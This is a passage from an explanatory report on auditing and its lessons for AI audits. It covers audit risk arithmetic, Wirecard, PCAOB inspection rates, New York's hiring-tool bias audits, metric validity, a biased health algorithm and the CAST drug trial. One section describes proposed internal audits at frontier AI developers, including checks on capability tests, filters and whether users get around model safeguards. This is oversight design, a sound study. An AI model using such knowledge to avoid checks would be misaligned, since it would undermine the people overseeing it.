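For the valuation of the bank's loans, the auditor might put inherent risk at 0.8, because future defaults are hard to estimate, and control risk at 0.5, because a competent team at the bank reviews the estimates. The chance that a material error has reached the accounts is then 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, or 40%. If the auditor wants an audit risk of 5%, the tests can have a detection risk of no more than 0.05 ÷ 0.4 = 0.125, which means missing a material error one time in eight.

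The auditor can't change inherent risk or control risk, only the amount and quality of the testing. If the auditor decides not to rely on the bank's controls, control risk is set to 1, the permitted detection risk falls to about 0.06, and the loans need more testing. For office rent, with an inherent risk of 0.2 and a control risk of 0.5, the permitted detection risk is 0.5, so a quick check is enough.

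The 5% is the share of all audits that miss a material error. In 100 audits like the loan audit, the model predicts 40 material errors, of which the tests catch 35 and miss five. Readers then see 65 clean reports, five of them wrong, so the chance that a given clean report is wrong is higher, at nearly 8%.

The decimals also make the auditor's estimates look more precise than they are. Nobody has measured the 0.8, and many firms just rate risks as high, medium or low. An auditor who optimistically put the inherent risk at 0.4 would accept a detection risk of 0.25. If the inherent risk was really 0.8, the audit risk would be 10%, and nothing in the auditor's files would show it. The PCAOB's standard calls audit risk "a function" of the other risks but does not tell auditors to multiply them. TSCPA's *Enhanced Auditor Guidance for Identifying and Assessing the Risk of Material Misstatement*,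 from the Texas society of accountants, does describe the risk of a material error as the product of inherent and control risk. Either way, the formula is a planning aid and is no more reliable than the judgements that go into it.

Multiplying the three risks works least well when someone is cheating. A dishonest finance director can overstate the loans, overrule the staff who object and forge the documents the auditor asks for. All three risks then rise together, but in the model a high score on one does not raise the others.

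Software now lets auditors test every transaction in some accounts, which removes the risk of an unlucky sample. Fieldguide, a software vendor, warns that testing everything against the wrong criteria gives "a clean-looking file that answers the wrong question". AI auditors will also be tempted to test everything, because a second AI model could read all of the chatbot's million conversations.

### What readers expect

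A financial audit is not designed to catch every problem. If the chatbot overcharged 3,000 customers by $1,000 each, the $3 million total would be well below materiality, and an auditor who followed every standard might never find it. The auditor also gives no opinion on whether the bank is a good business, since a badly run company can have accurate accounts. The auditor must, however, consider whether the bank is likely to survive the next year or so. Harm to customers affects the accounts only if it has a financial effect, such as fines, refunds or unpaid loans. For example, if the chatbot presses people into borrowing more than they need and they repay, the bank's profit rises.

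Many people think a clean report promises more than this. Brenda Porter, an accounting researcher, surveyed New Zealanders about what auditors should do and how well they did it. In *An Empirical Study of the Audit Expectation-Performance Gap* (1993), she divided the gap between what society expects of auditors and what it thinks it gets into three parts:

- deficient standards (50%), where people reasonably expect something that no law or professional rule requires;
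- unreasonable expectations (34%), where people want something that auditors could not provide at a sensible cost;
- deficient performance (16%), where auditors have a duty and people think they carry it out badly.

The percentages are shares of unmet expectations in one country over 30 years ago, so they don't measure how much money each kind of failure costs. The division has lasted because each part needs a different remedy. If the loan chatbot's auditor searches the logs carelessly and misses a leaked account number, the remedy is a better auditor. If there is no usable criterion for pressure on borrowers, a better auditor won't help until someone writes one. And no rule could let an auditor promise that the chatbot will never hurt anyone. For AI, deficient standards probably account for more than the 50% that Porter found, because few criteria exist.

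### Wirecard: outside the scope, or inside it and badly checked

In 2018 the stock market valued Wirecard, a German payments company, at about €24 billion, more than Deutsche Bank. Wirecard collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion of its cash, supposedly in Philippine bank accounts, probably did not exist. EY, one of the four largest accounting firms, had approved its financial statements for about a decade.

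Investors had some questions that EY's audit was never meant to answer. An auditor does not advise on whether a share price makes sense, or whether a payments company should depend so heavily on a few obscure partner firms in Asia and the Middle East, so stricter auditing under the same rules would not have answered those questions.

By contrast, the existence of the cash was within the audit's scope, and €1.9 billion was far above any plausible materiality threshold. Auditors usually check a cash balance by asking the bank directly how much is in the account. In 2020 the *Financial Times* reported that EY had gone more than three years without asking a Singapore bank that supposedly held up to €1 billion of Wirecard's money, and had relied instead on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and a trustee. EY blamed an elaborate fraud involving several parties. That was true, but auditors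 write to banks directly because a client might forge the paperwork. In 2023 Germany's audit regulator found that EY had breached its professional duties, fined it €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and other businesses of public interest.

Fraud is within the scope of an audit whenever it makes the accounts materially wrong. The SEC's *The Auditor's Responsibility for Fraud Detection* warns that auditors who concentrate on honest mistakes may overlook the risk of fraud. In Porter's terms, the auditors' failure to detect the missing cash was deficient performance, and a law requiring auditors to assess business models would not have fixed it.

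### How often inspectors find weak audits

In the United States, the PCAOB inspects a selection of audits each year. Its most serious kind of finding, a "Part I.A deficiency", means that the auditor signed the opinion without enough evidence to support it. Jha (2026), in *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*, gives the latest rates of these deficiencies, based on inspections of parts of 780 audits by 143 firms.

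| Audit firms | Deficient in 2024 | Deficient in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All inspected firms | 38% | 23% |
| Big Four in the US (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) | 20% | 8% |
| US firms outside the global networks, with over 100 listed clients | 52% | 18% |
| US firms outside the global networks, with 100 or fewer | 53% | 32% |
| Non-US firms in the global networks | 24% | 26% |
| Non-US firms outside the global networks | 76% | 58% |

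Accounts can be correct even when the audit of them is deficient. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) lists three deficient audits among the 64 inspected, none of them in the category for incorrect opinions. At one consumer goods company, Deloitte tested no controls over the accuracy of the prices used to record revenue in some business units, and one of its samples was too small. The revenue may still have been correct, but Deloitte did not have the evidence to conclude that it was.

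The rates also don't represent all audits, because inspectors mostly pick the ones they think are risky. Of the 64 Deloitte audits, they chose 48 for risk and 12 at random. Within each audit, they concentrate on the difficult areas, much as auditors do.

A post on Columbia Law School's blog, *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), puts the odds that chance explains the Big Four's improvement at 1 in 14,000, and estimates that earlier trends would have led to a rate of 14% to 17%. The SEC had meanwhile replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. The writer suspects that the board or the SEC removed some of the inspectors' findings, but admits that this is speculation. EY credits its own fall from 28% to 5% to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff, according to *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB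 audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026). Worldwide, inspectors reported slightly more audits with problems in 2025 than in 2024, according to Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*. The American improvement may well be real, but laxer inspections would produce the same numbers.

Even so, these figures give investors some idea of how often auditors fall short on work within their scope. No regulator publishes similar figures for AI auditors.

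### Materiality without a common unit

Assertions carry over to AI fairly well. When the bank states that 97% of its chatbot's quotes are correct, it is also claiming that the logged conversations took place, that the log includes all of them and that someone marked the answers correctly. An auditor who samples the log learns nothing about conversations it omits, such as those that crashed halfway through. Risk ratings are harder to transfer. An accountant who rates revenue as high risk can draw on decades of cases of companies misstating it, whereas an auditor of a new AI model has few past failures to learn from.

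Materiality is even harder to apply to the chatbot, because its errors have no common unit. A financial auditor can compare an overvalued loan with an unpaid bill, and add them together, because both are measured in dollars. The chatbot's auditor has to weigh a misquoted interest rate, a leaked account number and a careless reply to a customer in despair, and has no sensible way to combine them into a total that can be compared with a limit.

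The auditor could convert every harm into money, perhaps by estimating what a court would award. But courts often base compensation on lost income, so the same injury would count for less if the customer earned less. The Illinois legislators did not attempt a conversion. They set separate thresholds for harm to people and damage to property, so an incident that kills 40 people and destroys $900 million of property meets neither.

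Materiality also depends on whose decisions the auditor considers. Investors read a company's accounts and can lose money if the accounts are wrong. The reader of a chatbot audit may be a business partner of the bank, while the people at risk are customers who will never see the report. An error that would not change the partner's decision could still ruin a customer.

An average error rate can also hide a high error rate in a small group. Suppose 1,000,000 people each ask the chatbot one question, and the criteria allow an error rate of up to 2%. The chatbot gets 20% of answers wrong for the 5,000 people who write in Vietnamese and 1% wrong for the other 995,000. That makes 1,000 + 9,950 = 10,950 errors, or about 1.1%, so the chatbot passes. It would pass even if it got every question in Vietnamese wrong, because the overall rate would still be only about 1.5%.

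The SEC's staff has addressed a version of this problem in accounting. An error in a small part of a business can be material, the staff wrote, if managers have presented that part as important to future profits. The staff also does not let one material error cancel another, as when a company overstates its revenue and its expenses by the same amount. But this guidance is meant to protect investors, so an error that affects only the bank's Vietnamese-speaking customers is unlikely to be material if the bank earns little from them.

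One remedy is to apply the 2% limit to each group separately, which would make the chatbot fail. This works only for groups that someone thought to list, and the bank may not know which of its customers are dyslexic, for example. Small groups also need deliberate sampling, because 2,000 conversations drawn at random would include only about ten in Vietnamese. Combining 20 languages, five age bands and two sexes gives 200 groups, some of which could fail by chance because of the sample. The auditor will have to settle for a short list, which is still much better than a single average, provided the report names the groups.

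Another remedy is to set a separate materiality threshold for each kind of harm, as accountants already do for directors' pay. The bank's criteria might allow 2% of prices to be wrong but treat any leak of account details as material. Nobody then has to decide how many misquoted rates equal one leak, but the auditor still has to divide a fixed number of hours between prices and leaks. Companies often do this by scoring each risk from 1 to 5 for severity and for likelihood, and multiplying the two. On that scale, a very unlikely death (5 × 1) gets the same score as a near-certain nuisance (1 × 5), which few people would accept if they saw the two side by side. The scores are therefore useful for starting a discussion about priorities, but shouldn't determine its outcome.

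### Internal audit at frontier developers

Some researchers want frontier developers to set up internal audit departments to rank their own risks in this way. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, credit Jonas Schuett with one of the first arguments for the idea, in 2024. Internal auditors usually work for the company but report directly to its board. Their work is not an audit in the strict sense, because they are less independent than the outside auditors that Illinois will require and they write mainly for the board. It resembles the job the White House accord gives each company's internal team.

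Under the proposal, a chief audit executive assesses the company's risks and draws up a plan of what to examine, typically over the next 12 months, for the board to approve. The plan covers three levels. At the model level, auditors check whether tests for dangerous capabilities reflect how the model really behaves and whether its filters block harmful answers. At the system level, they check the surrounding defences, such as the security of model weights and the monitoring of users. At the governance level, they check who can approve or stop a release and whether those people get the right information.

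Gomez and colleagues rate model-level audits as the most expensive, the most disruptive and the quickest to go out of date, and governance audits as the reverse. These ratings are judgements, but they seem plausible, and they suggest that a company short of time or money will tend to choose governance audits. The paper gives the example of Equifax, a credit-reporting company that suffered a huge data breach in 2017. Equifax had documented its risks and incident procedures but had failed to patch known weaknesses in its software. System-level audits are limited too, since they can show whether a company would notice users getting around a model's safeguards, but not how often users succeed. Gomez and colleagues therefore see most value in combining the levels.

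The usual audit schedule is also hard to apply to frontier AI. Internal auditors in most industries review high-risk areas about once a year and low-risk ones every two or three years. By the paper's figures, frontier developers were releasing a major model about every 110 days, so an annual review could be three models out of date before the next one. Gomez and colleagues keep the annual cycle as a baseline and suggest more frequent audits after serious incidents or for the highest risks. They also suggest quick reviews of six to eight weeks when something unexpected happens, which would give only limited assurance. More frequent audits take up more of the time of the safety staff who have to answer the auditors' questions.

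Gomez and colleagues favour giving the work to a chief audit executive inside the company, who can bring in outside specialists. That person would know where the risks are and could restrict the most sensitive material to employees. But their plan is for catastrophic risks, so a chatbot that gives 5,000 Vietnamese speakers bad advice about loans would rank near the bottom, if it appeared at all.

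## One metric fixed by law: New York's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 leaves auditors of hiring software much less to decide than the loan chatbot's auditor, who had to choose what to measure and how to weigh one kind of error against another. Since July 2023, the city has barred employers from using certain automated tools to hire or promote people unless an independent auditor has calculated the tool's impact ratio within the past year. The ratio compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates who live in the city that it uses the tool. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that New York was the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems.

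### Which tools count

The New York City Administrative Code (2021) covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to produce a simplified output, such as a score or a recommendation, and that "substantially" assists or replaces human discretion in screening people. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, gave that word a narrow meaning. Under DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), a tool counts only if the employer:

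- relies on its output alone;
- gives its output more weight than any other criterion; or
- uses its output to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgement.

Suppose two employers buy the same program for scoring résumés. The first weights the score at 40% and the interview and references at 30% each, so it needs an audit. The second weights the score and the interview at 40% each and the references at 20%, so it doesn't need an audit, because the score doesn't outweigh the interview. Applicants can't see these weights, and each employer decides for itself whether the law applies.

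Software that searches a résumé database and invites people to apply also falls outside the law, according to DCWP's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). The law covers only people who have applied for a specific job. It would not require an audit of such software even if the software never invited any women.

### The impact ratio

A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom the tool moves forward. The group's impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest rate of any group. DCWP gives the example of a résumé screener that selects 667 of 1,390 men (48%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47%). The men's ratio is 1, and the women's is 0.47 ÷ 0.48, or about 0.98.

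The auditor repeats the calculation for seven categories of race or ethnicity and for the 14 combinations of race and sex. The combinations matter because a tool could select women and Black applicants at reasonable rates overall while rejecting most Black women. If the tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants and compares those shares.

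The auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In the department's example, the lowest of the 14 combined ratios is 0.79, for Native American or Alaska Native women. The tool selected seven of the 17 women in this group. If it had selected one more, the ratio would have been 0.90, so the figure is weak evidence. But it is also the only ratio in the example below 0.8, and an auditor could use the exemption to omit it. The published summary must still give the group's size and selection rate, so a reader could calculate the ratio.

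The figure of 0.8 comes from the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in federal guidelines on hiring. Federal agencies generally treated a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of "adverse impact", which called for a closer look but did not prove discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. DCWP confirms that the law requires no particular action in response to the results, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

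The department's rule gives the example of a tool that scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". Only three of the 12 Asian women score above the median, which gives them an impact ratio of 0.33. Local Law 144 would let the employer publish that number and keep using the tool.

A New York bias audit therefore has a metric but no criterion for judging the result. In that respect it looks more like an agreed-upon procedures report than an audit, since such reports leave readers to draw their own conclusions.

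### How a tool can score 0.9 and still be unfair

Suppose 200 people apply for a job, 100 from each of two groups, and half of each group are qualified.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Qualified applicants | 50 | 50 |
| Applicants selected | 50 | 45 |
| Qualified applicants selected | 45 | 25 |
| Unqualified applicants selected | 5 | 20 |

The selection rates are 50% and 45%, so the second group's impact ratio is 0.45 ÷ 0.50 = 0.9, above four-fifths. But a qualified applicant has a 90% chance of selection in the first group (45 of 50) and a 50% chance in the second (25 of 50). The tool does little better than guessing for the second group, since it also selects 40% of that group's unqualified applicants. This could happen if the developer trained the tool mostly on records of employees from the first group. The employer might then notice that 20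 of the 45 people selected from the second group can't do the job, and blame the group instead of the software.

The ratio can also be low when a tool makes no mistakes. If 60 people in the first group and 40 in the second were qualified, a tool that selected exactly those 100 people would have an impact ratio of 0.67. The employer might still have a problem with how it recruits.

An auditor would find the unfairness in the first example by comparing the selection rates of qualified applicants. That requires deciding who is qualified, but employers rarely learn how the people they rejected would have performed. Employers do know whom they selected, so the impact ratio is practical to calculate, even though it has poor construct validity as a measure of fairness.

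For tools that give scores, using the median can also hide a gap between groups among the top scorers. Suppose 50 people from each group score above the median, so the ratio is 1. The employer interviews only the top 20, and 18 of them come from the first group. At the interview cut-off, the second group's ratio is 2 ÷ 18, or 0.11, but the employer doesn't have to publish that number.

### What the auditor does not have to check

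- **Age and disability.** The law takes its categories from a federal form on which employers report their staff by sex and by race or ethnicity. The first case of algorithmic hiring bias that federal regulators settled, in 2023, involved software that automatically screened out older applicants, according to Wright and colleagues. A New York bias audit would not have looked for that.
- **Whether the score predicts job performance.** A tool that chose people by lottery would have impact ratios close to 1 for every large group. The auditor of the "culture fit" tool does not have to ask what culture fit is, or whether people who have it do better work.
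- **What happens to people whose sex or race is unknown.** The auditor counts them and leaves them out of the calculations. The department does not let auditors infer the missing information, for example by guessing from names.

The department may have had good reasons for the last rule, since guessing someone's race from a name is unreliable and many applicants would object to it. Without guessing, the auditor could still report how often the tool selected people in the unknown group, but the rule requires only the number of people in that group.

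### How few employers post an audit

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search the websites of 391 employers for audits. The students searched as a determined job-seeker might, for up to 30 minutes per employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers with job openings in New York at the time, 14 (5%) had posted an audit.

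The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used hiring software, and others may have decided that the law didn't cover theirs. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. One employer posted an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that its tool fell outside the law. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether there should have been one. The sample consisted largely of companies that hire Cornell graduates, so the rate could be different for employers such as warehouses and restaurants.

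Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the audits that employers posted were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study believed that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search.

An employer with bad results has a reason not to post them. A ratio of 0.6 could become evidence in a discrimination lawsuit, while the penalty for not posting is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or about $550,000 for a violation that lasts a year. The published ratios are therefore probably better than those of hiring tools in general, though nobody knows by how much.

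### What the posted audits contain

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, in *Auditing the Audits* (2025), spent more than a year searching for every audit posted under the law. By early November 2024 they had found 116 audits in 44 reports, counting each combination of tool and job position as a separate audit. They found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, although more than 98% of those companies use applicant tracking software, according to an industry report.

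In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This figure counts audits, while the nine out of 386 in the earlier study counts individual ratios, so the two don't necessarily conflict. A full audit contains 23 ratios (two for sex, seven for race and 14 for the combinations). If each had a 2.3% chance of falling below 0.8, independently of the others, about 42% of audits would contain at least one low ratio. All the low ratios that Gerchick and colleagues found were for race or for combinations of race and sex, so an audit by sex alone would have included none of them.

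Missing information makes the ratios much less certain. In 83% of the audits, the auditor lacked the sex or race of some applicants, and in several, these applicants far outnumbered the rest. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far the missing data could shift a group's selection rate. If a tool selected *s* of the group's *n* known applicants, and the sex or race of *x* more applicants is unknown, the group's true selection rate could be anywhere from *s* ÷ (*n* + *x*) to (*s* + *x*) ÷ (*n* + *x*).

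Suppose a tool selects 50% of men and 45 of 100 women, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.9. Another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's rate would be 45 ÷ 150 = 30% and the ratio would be 0.6. If the tool selected all 50 women instead, their rate would be 95 ÷ 150 = 63% and the ratio would be about 1.27.

By this method, the true ratio could have been below 0.8 for 70% of the published ratios. The researchers acknowledge that this is a worst case, because the unknown applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix of sexes and races as the known ones, the share fell to 28%. Even 28% is high enough to give readers reason to doubt a published ratio of 0.85 when the sex or race of many applicants is unknown.

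An employer can also rely on an audit that pools data from several employers using the same tool, if it has contributed its own data or has never used the tool. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply to a small firm, and the tool selects 50% of one group and 25% of the other. If the auditor adds 4,900 applicants from each group at other employers, where the tool selects both groups at 50%, the pooled ratio is 0.99. The small firm can post the 0.99 even though its own ratio is 0.5.

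When there is too little historical data, the auditor may use test data, as about 16% of the reports did. DCWP has set no requirements for how to produce test data. Gerchick and colleagues found audits in which the applicants' scores came from a random number generator, and another in which the test data gave every group the same selection rate. These audits show very little about how the tools treat real applicants.

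Job-seekers would not learn about most of these problems from companies' descriptions of the results. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were free of any bias, although the public version of the audit did not give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool on anything.

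### The city found one problem and the state found 17

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a report on how well the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. DCWP had reviewed 32 companies' posted audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same set and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the problems concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the posting of results. Both work for DCI Consulting Group, which conducts bias audits.

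The 17 are potential violations, and some companies may account for more than one. The 32 companies came from researchers' lists of employers with published audits, so the comparison doesn't cover employers that posted none. It does show that two government offices reading the same documents, with the same formula available, could disagree widely about whether companies had followed the rules.

The city relied mainly on complaints to find violations. When the Comptroller's staff tested the city's 311 helpline, 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department. In one call, the operator told a staff member posing as a victim to complain to the employer. A small number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that employers were obeying the law.

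Timko and Schmidt report that the department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised better handling of complaints, more thorough reviews of audits and more use of the city's technology office. It declined to set up a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints, or to investigate fully those the Comptroller had identified. The department saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and cited its limited resources.

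The audit rules appear not to have changed in 2026. DCWP's *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027* (2026) lists the rules the department plans to write between July 2026 and June 2027, and none of them cover hiring software. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic tools affect the city's own employees, but does not change employers' audit duties. Enforcement may become stricter. In *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects the department to be more aggressive in general under its new commissioner, Sam Levine.

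### What is left of the case for a fixed metric

A legislature that fixes the metric can expect audits to be cheap, because the auditor only has to count and divide, and the results to be comparable, because everyone calculates the same thing. The results should also be hard to dispute, because neither the employer nor the auditor can pick a flattering definition of fairness. DCWP also noted that its calculations were consistent with the federal guidelines, so employers and their lawyers already knew the method.

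The calculation is simple, but the data are harder to get. The employer often leases the tool from a vendor that holds much of the information, and auditors have reported trouble obtaining what they needed. The city has no central register of audits, so Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours finding and processing the ones they studied.

Comparability has been the weakest point. One employer may get a ratio of 0.9 from its own applicants, another from pooled data and a third from invented scores. In 62% of the audits, the researchers could not tell which jobs the tool was used for. A job-seeker who compared two employers' ratios would often be comparing different things. They could also do little with the comparison, because the law does not require employers to offer another way to apply.

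Even the formula was open to interpretation. The rule compares each group with the most-selected one, so no impact ratio should exceed 1, yet 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1. This is less alarming than it sounds because most of these audits came from one firm, DCI, which had tested one vendor's tools for four employers and used its own method of combining data. Still, a single auditor's reading of the formula affected about half of the published audits.

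The strongest remaining argument for the fixed metric is that it lets outsiders check auditors' work. Because auditors had to publish the same few numbers, Gerchick and colleagues could recalculate ratios, estimate the effect of missing data and spot impossible values. The Illinois audits will be much harder to compare because each AI developer writes most of its own criteria.

The city could also keep the metric and fix several of the problems by maintaining a public register, requiring ratios at the cut-off the employer actually uses, and asking for the selection rate of people whose group is unknown. None of these changes would detect the tool that selects 90% of qualified applicants from one group and 50% from the other, or show whether the law has reduced discrimination, which Wright and colleagues consider impossible to determine from what employers publish.

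The department describes its calculations as a minimum, so an auditor can also cover age or disability, or test whether the scores predict good work. Nearly every audit that Gerchick and colleagues read covered only the categories the law requires. An employer has little reason to pay for an extra number that could later help someone sue it.

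## When a proxy improves and the outcome does not: lessons from medicines

New York's impact ratio is a proxy for fair hiring. A proxy is a measurable quantity used in place of the outcome people care about. Most metrics in AI audits are proxies, because the outcomes are slow or expensive to observe. Medical researchers have spent decades comparing proxies with outcomes, and found that some proxies worked well while others improved even as more patients died.

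### Whether a metric measures what people think it measures

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) says that computer scientists often treat a property and the number they use for it as the same thing. Social scientists distinguish the two, and use the word "construct" for a property that nobody can observe directly, such as a teacher's effectiveness or a defendant's risk of reoffending. Construct validity is the degree to which a metric measures the construct its users say it measures.

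Britain's Universal Credit benefits system measured a claimant's monthly income by adding up the wages received in a one-month window. Someone earning £1,000 a month who was paid on 30 March and again on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and so lose benefits, even though an auditor checking the system's addition would have found no errors.

A metric should at least be reliable, meaning that it gives similar results when someone measures the same thing twice. Many American school districts score teachers by the change in their students' test results. Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with 26 years' experience, scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, and his teaching is unlikely to have improved that much. But reliability isn't enough, since a formula that gave every teacher 50 would be perfectly reliable.

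Jacobs and Wallach describe seven tests of construct validity. The bank with the loan chatbot might measure bad advice by counting customers' complaints.

- **Face validity:** the numbers look plausible. Complaints should rise in a month when the chatbot misquotes prices.
- **Content validity:** the metric covers the whole property and nothing else. Complaints leave out customers who never realise they overpaid, and include people who were annoyed by a slow website.
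- **Convergent validity:** the metric agrees with other well-tested measures of the same thing, such as a review of the conversations by loan advisers.
- **Discriminant validity:** the metric doesn't mostly track something else. Complaints might largely reflect how confident customers are at writing to a bank.
- **Predictive validity:** the metric predicts related facts that did not go into it, such as missed payments.
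- **Hypothesis validity:** the metric supports what researchers already have reason to believe, for example that bad advice hurts people without savings more.
- **Consequential validity:** people can use the metric without doing damage. If the bank fixes only what customers complain about, those who rarely complain will keep getting bad advice.

Validity is a matter of degree, so an auditor has to judge whether a metric is good enough for a particular use. Few auditors will have time for all seven tests. Predictive validity is probably the most useful, because it can link the metric to something that happened to people.

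Some constructs, such as fairness, have more than one reasonable meaning. ProPublica called COMPAS unfair because it wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants. Northpointe, the developer, replied that a high-risk rating meant the same probability of reoffending for both groups. Both can be true. Suppose the police re-arrest 60 of 100 defendants in one group and 30 of 100 in another. A tool rates 60 people in the first group and 20 in the second as high risk, and the police re-arrest 75% of those people in each group. The tool has wrongly rated 15 of the 40 people in the first group whom the police did not re-arrest (38%), but only five of the 70 in the second (7%). When the re-arrest rates differ, an imperfect tool can't satisfy both definitions. Jacobs and Wallach argue that choosing between them is a choice about values. An auditor who reports only that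 a tool is "fair" has made that choice without telling the reader.

### A health algorithm that predicted costs instead of illness

American hospitals and insurers run programs that give people with complex illnesses extra appointments and dedicated nurses, and they use software to choose the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used example that affects millions of people. The software did not use race. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the following year, on the assumption that the most expensive patients had the greatest needs.

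Obermeyer and colleagues compared Black and white patients who had the same algorithm score. Their main sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large hospital between 2013 and 2015. They had the algorithm's inputs, scores and objective, as well as patients' later medical records, which is far more than most auditors get.

The algorithm was close to unbiased when judged by costs but badly biased when judged by health. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and white patients $4,995. At the score that automatically identified patients for the program, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients. The Black patients also had more severe diabetes and high blood pressure.

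The two results differ because less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, about $1,800 a year less for the same number of chronic illnesses. The paper suggests several reasons, including barriers such as transport, jobs and childcare, distrust of the health system, and discrimination by doctors. An algorithm that predicted costs accurately would therefore underestimate Black patients' needs.

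To estimate the size of the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the program's threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients in the automatically identified group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also trained three new algorithms on the same kind of data, changing only the label, which is the outcome an algorithm learns to predict. The table describes the 3% of patients each algorithm rated as highest risk.

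| Label | Share of all patients' costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Training the algorithm to predict illness instead of costs nearly doubled the share of Black patients, but made the algorithm somewhat worse at finding patients with high costs. The share was still well below the simulation's 46.5%, probably in part because the simulation used illnesses that no algorithm could have predicted perfectly.

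The algorithm's developer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Using a new label that combined health and costs reduced the difference by 84%, to 7,758.

Human review had helped much less. Doctors made many of the final decisions, and 19.2% of enrolled patients were Black, compared with the 18.3% the researchers would expect if doctors had chosen randomly among patients with similar scores.

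An ordinary audit could easily have missed all this. The Society of Actuaries had evaluated ten of the most widely used algorithms, including this one, by how well they predicted costs. An auditor who used that criterion would have found little wrong, even when comparing results by race. The number of chronic illnesses is also a proxy, because it includes only those a doctor has diagnosed. If Black patients see doctors less often, more of their illnesses will be missing from the records, and the real gap may be larger than the measured one.

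### Drugs that fixed the heartbeat and killed the patient

In medicine, a surrogate endpoint is a laboratory or clinical measure that stands in for survival or for how patients feel and function. Surrogates save time. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) reports that in one type of early breast cancer, 20% of patients have a recurrence or die within about six years, but it takes about 13 years for 20% to die. A trial that counts recurrences as well as deaths could finish in about half the time.

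In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart attack survivors who had frequent extra heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed the extra beats, so it was reasonable to hope they would also save lives. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved flecainide in 1985 for a different rhythm disorder, and the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began in 1987, according to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*.

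The investigators first gave each patient one or more of the drugs and kept only the patients whose extra beats the drugs suppressed. By March 1989, 1,727 of 2,309 recruits had met this condition (*Preliminary report*, 1989). The investigators then randomly assigned these patients to the drug or a placebo, so treatment had already worked for everyone in the comparison, as measured by the surrogate.

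The investigators stopped the encainide and flecainide parts of the trial in 1989 because too many patients were dying. NEJM Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991) gives the final totals after an average of 10 months.

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from irregular heartbeats | 43 | 16 |
| Deaths from other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
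| Other deaths | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The drugs made patients about 2.4 times as likely to die, causing 48 extra deaths per 1,000 patients in less than a year. The investigators did not know why. They kept testing a third drug, moricizine, and had to stop that too.

CAST is the most famous case. *Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases* gives another example, fluoride, which increased bone density in people with osteoporosis but led to more fractures.

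### Why correlation is not enough

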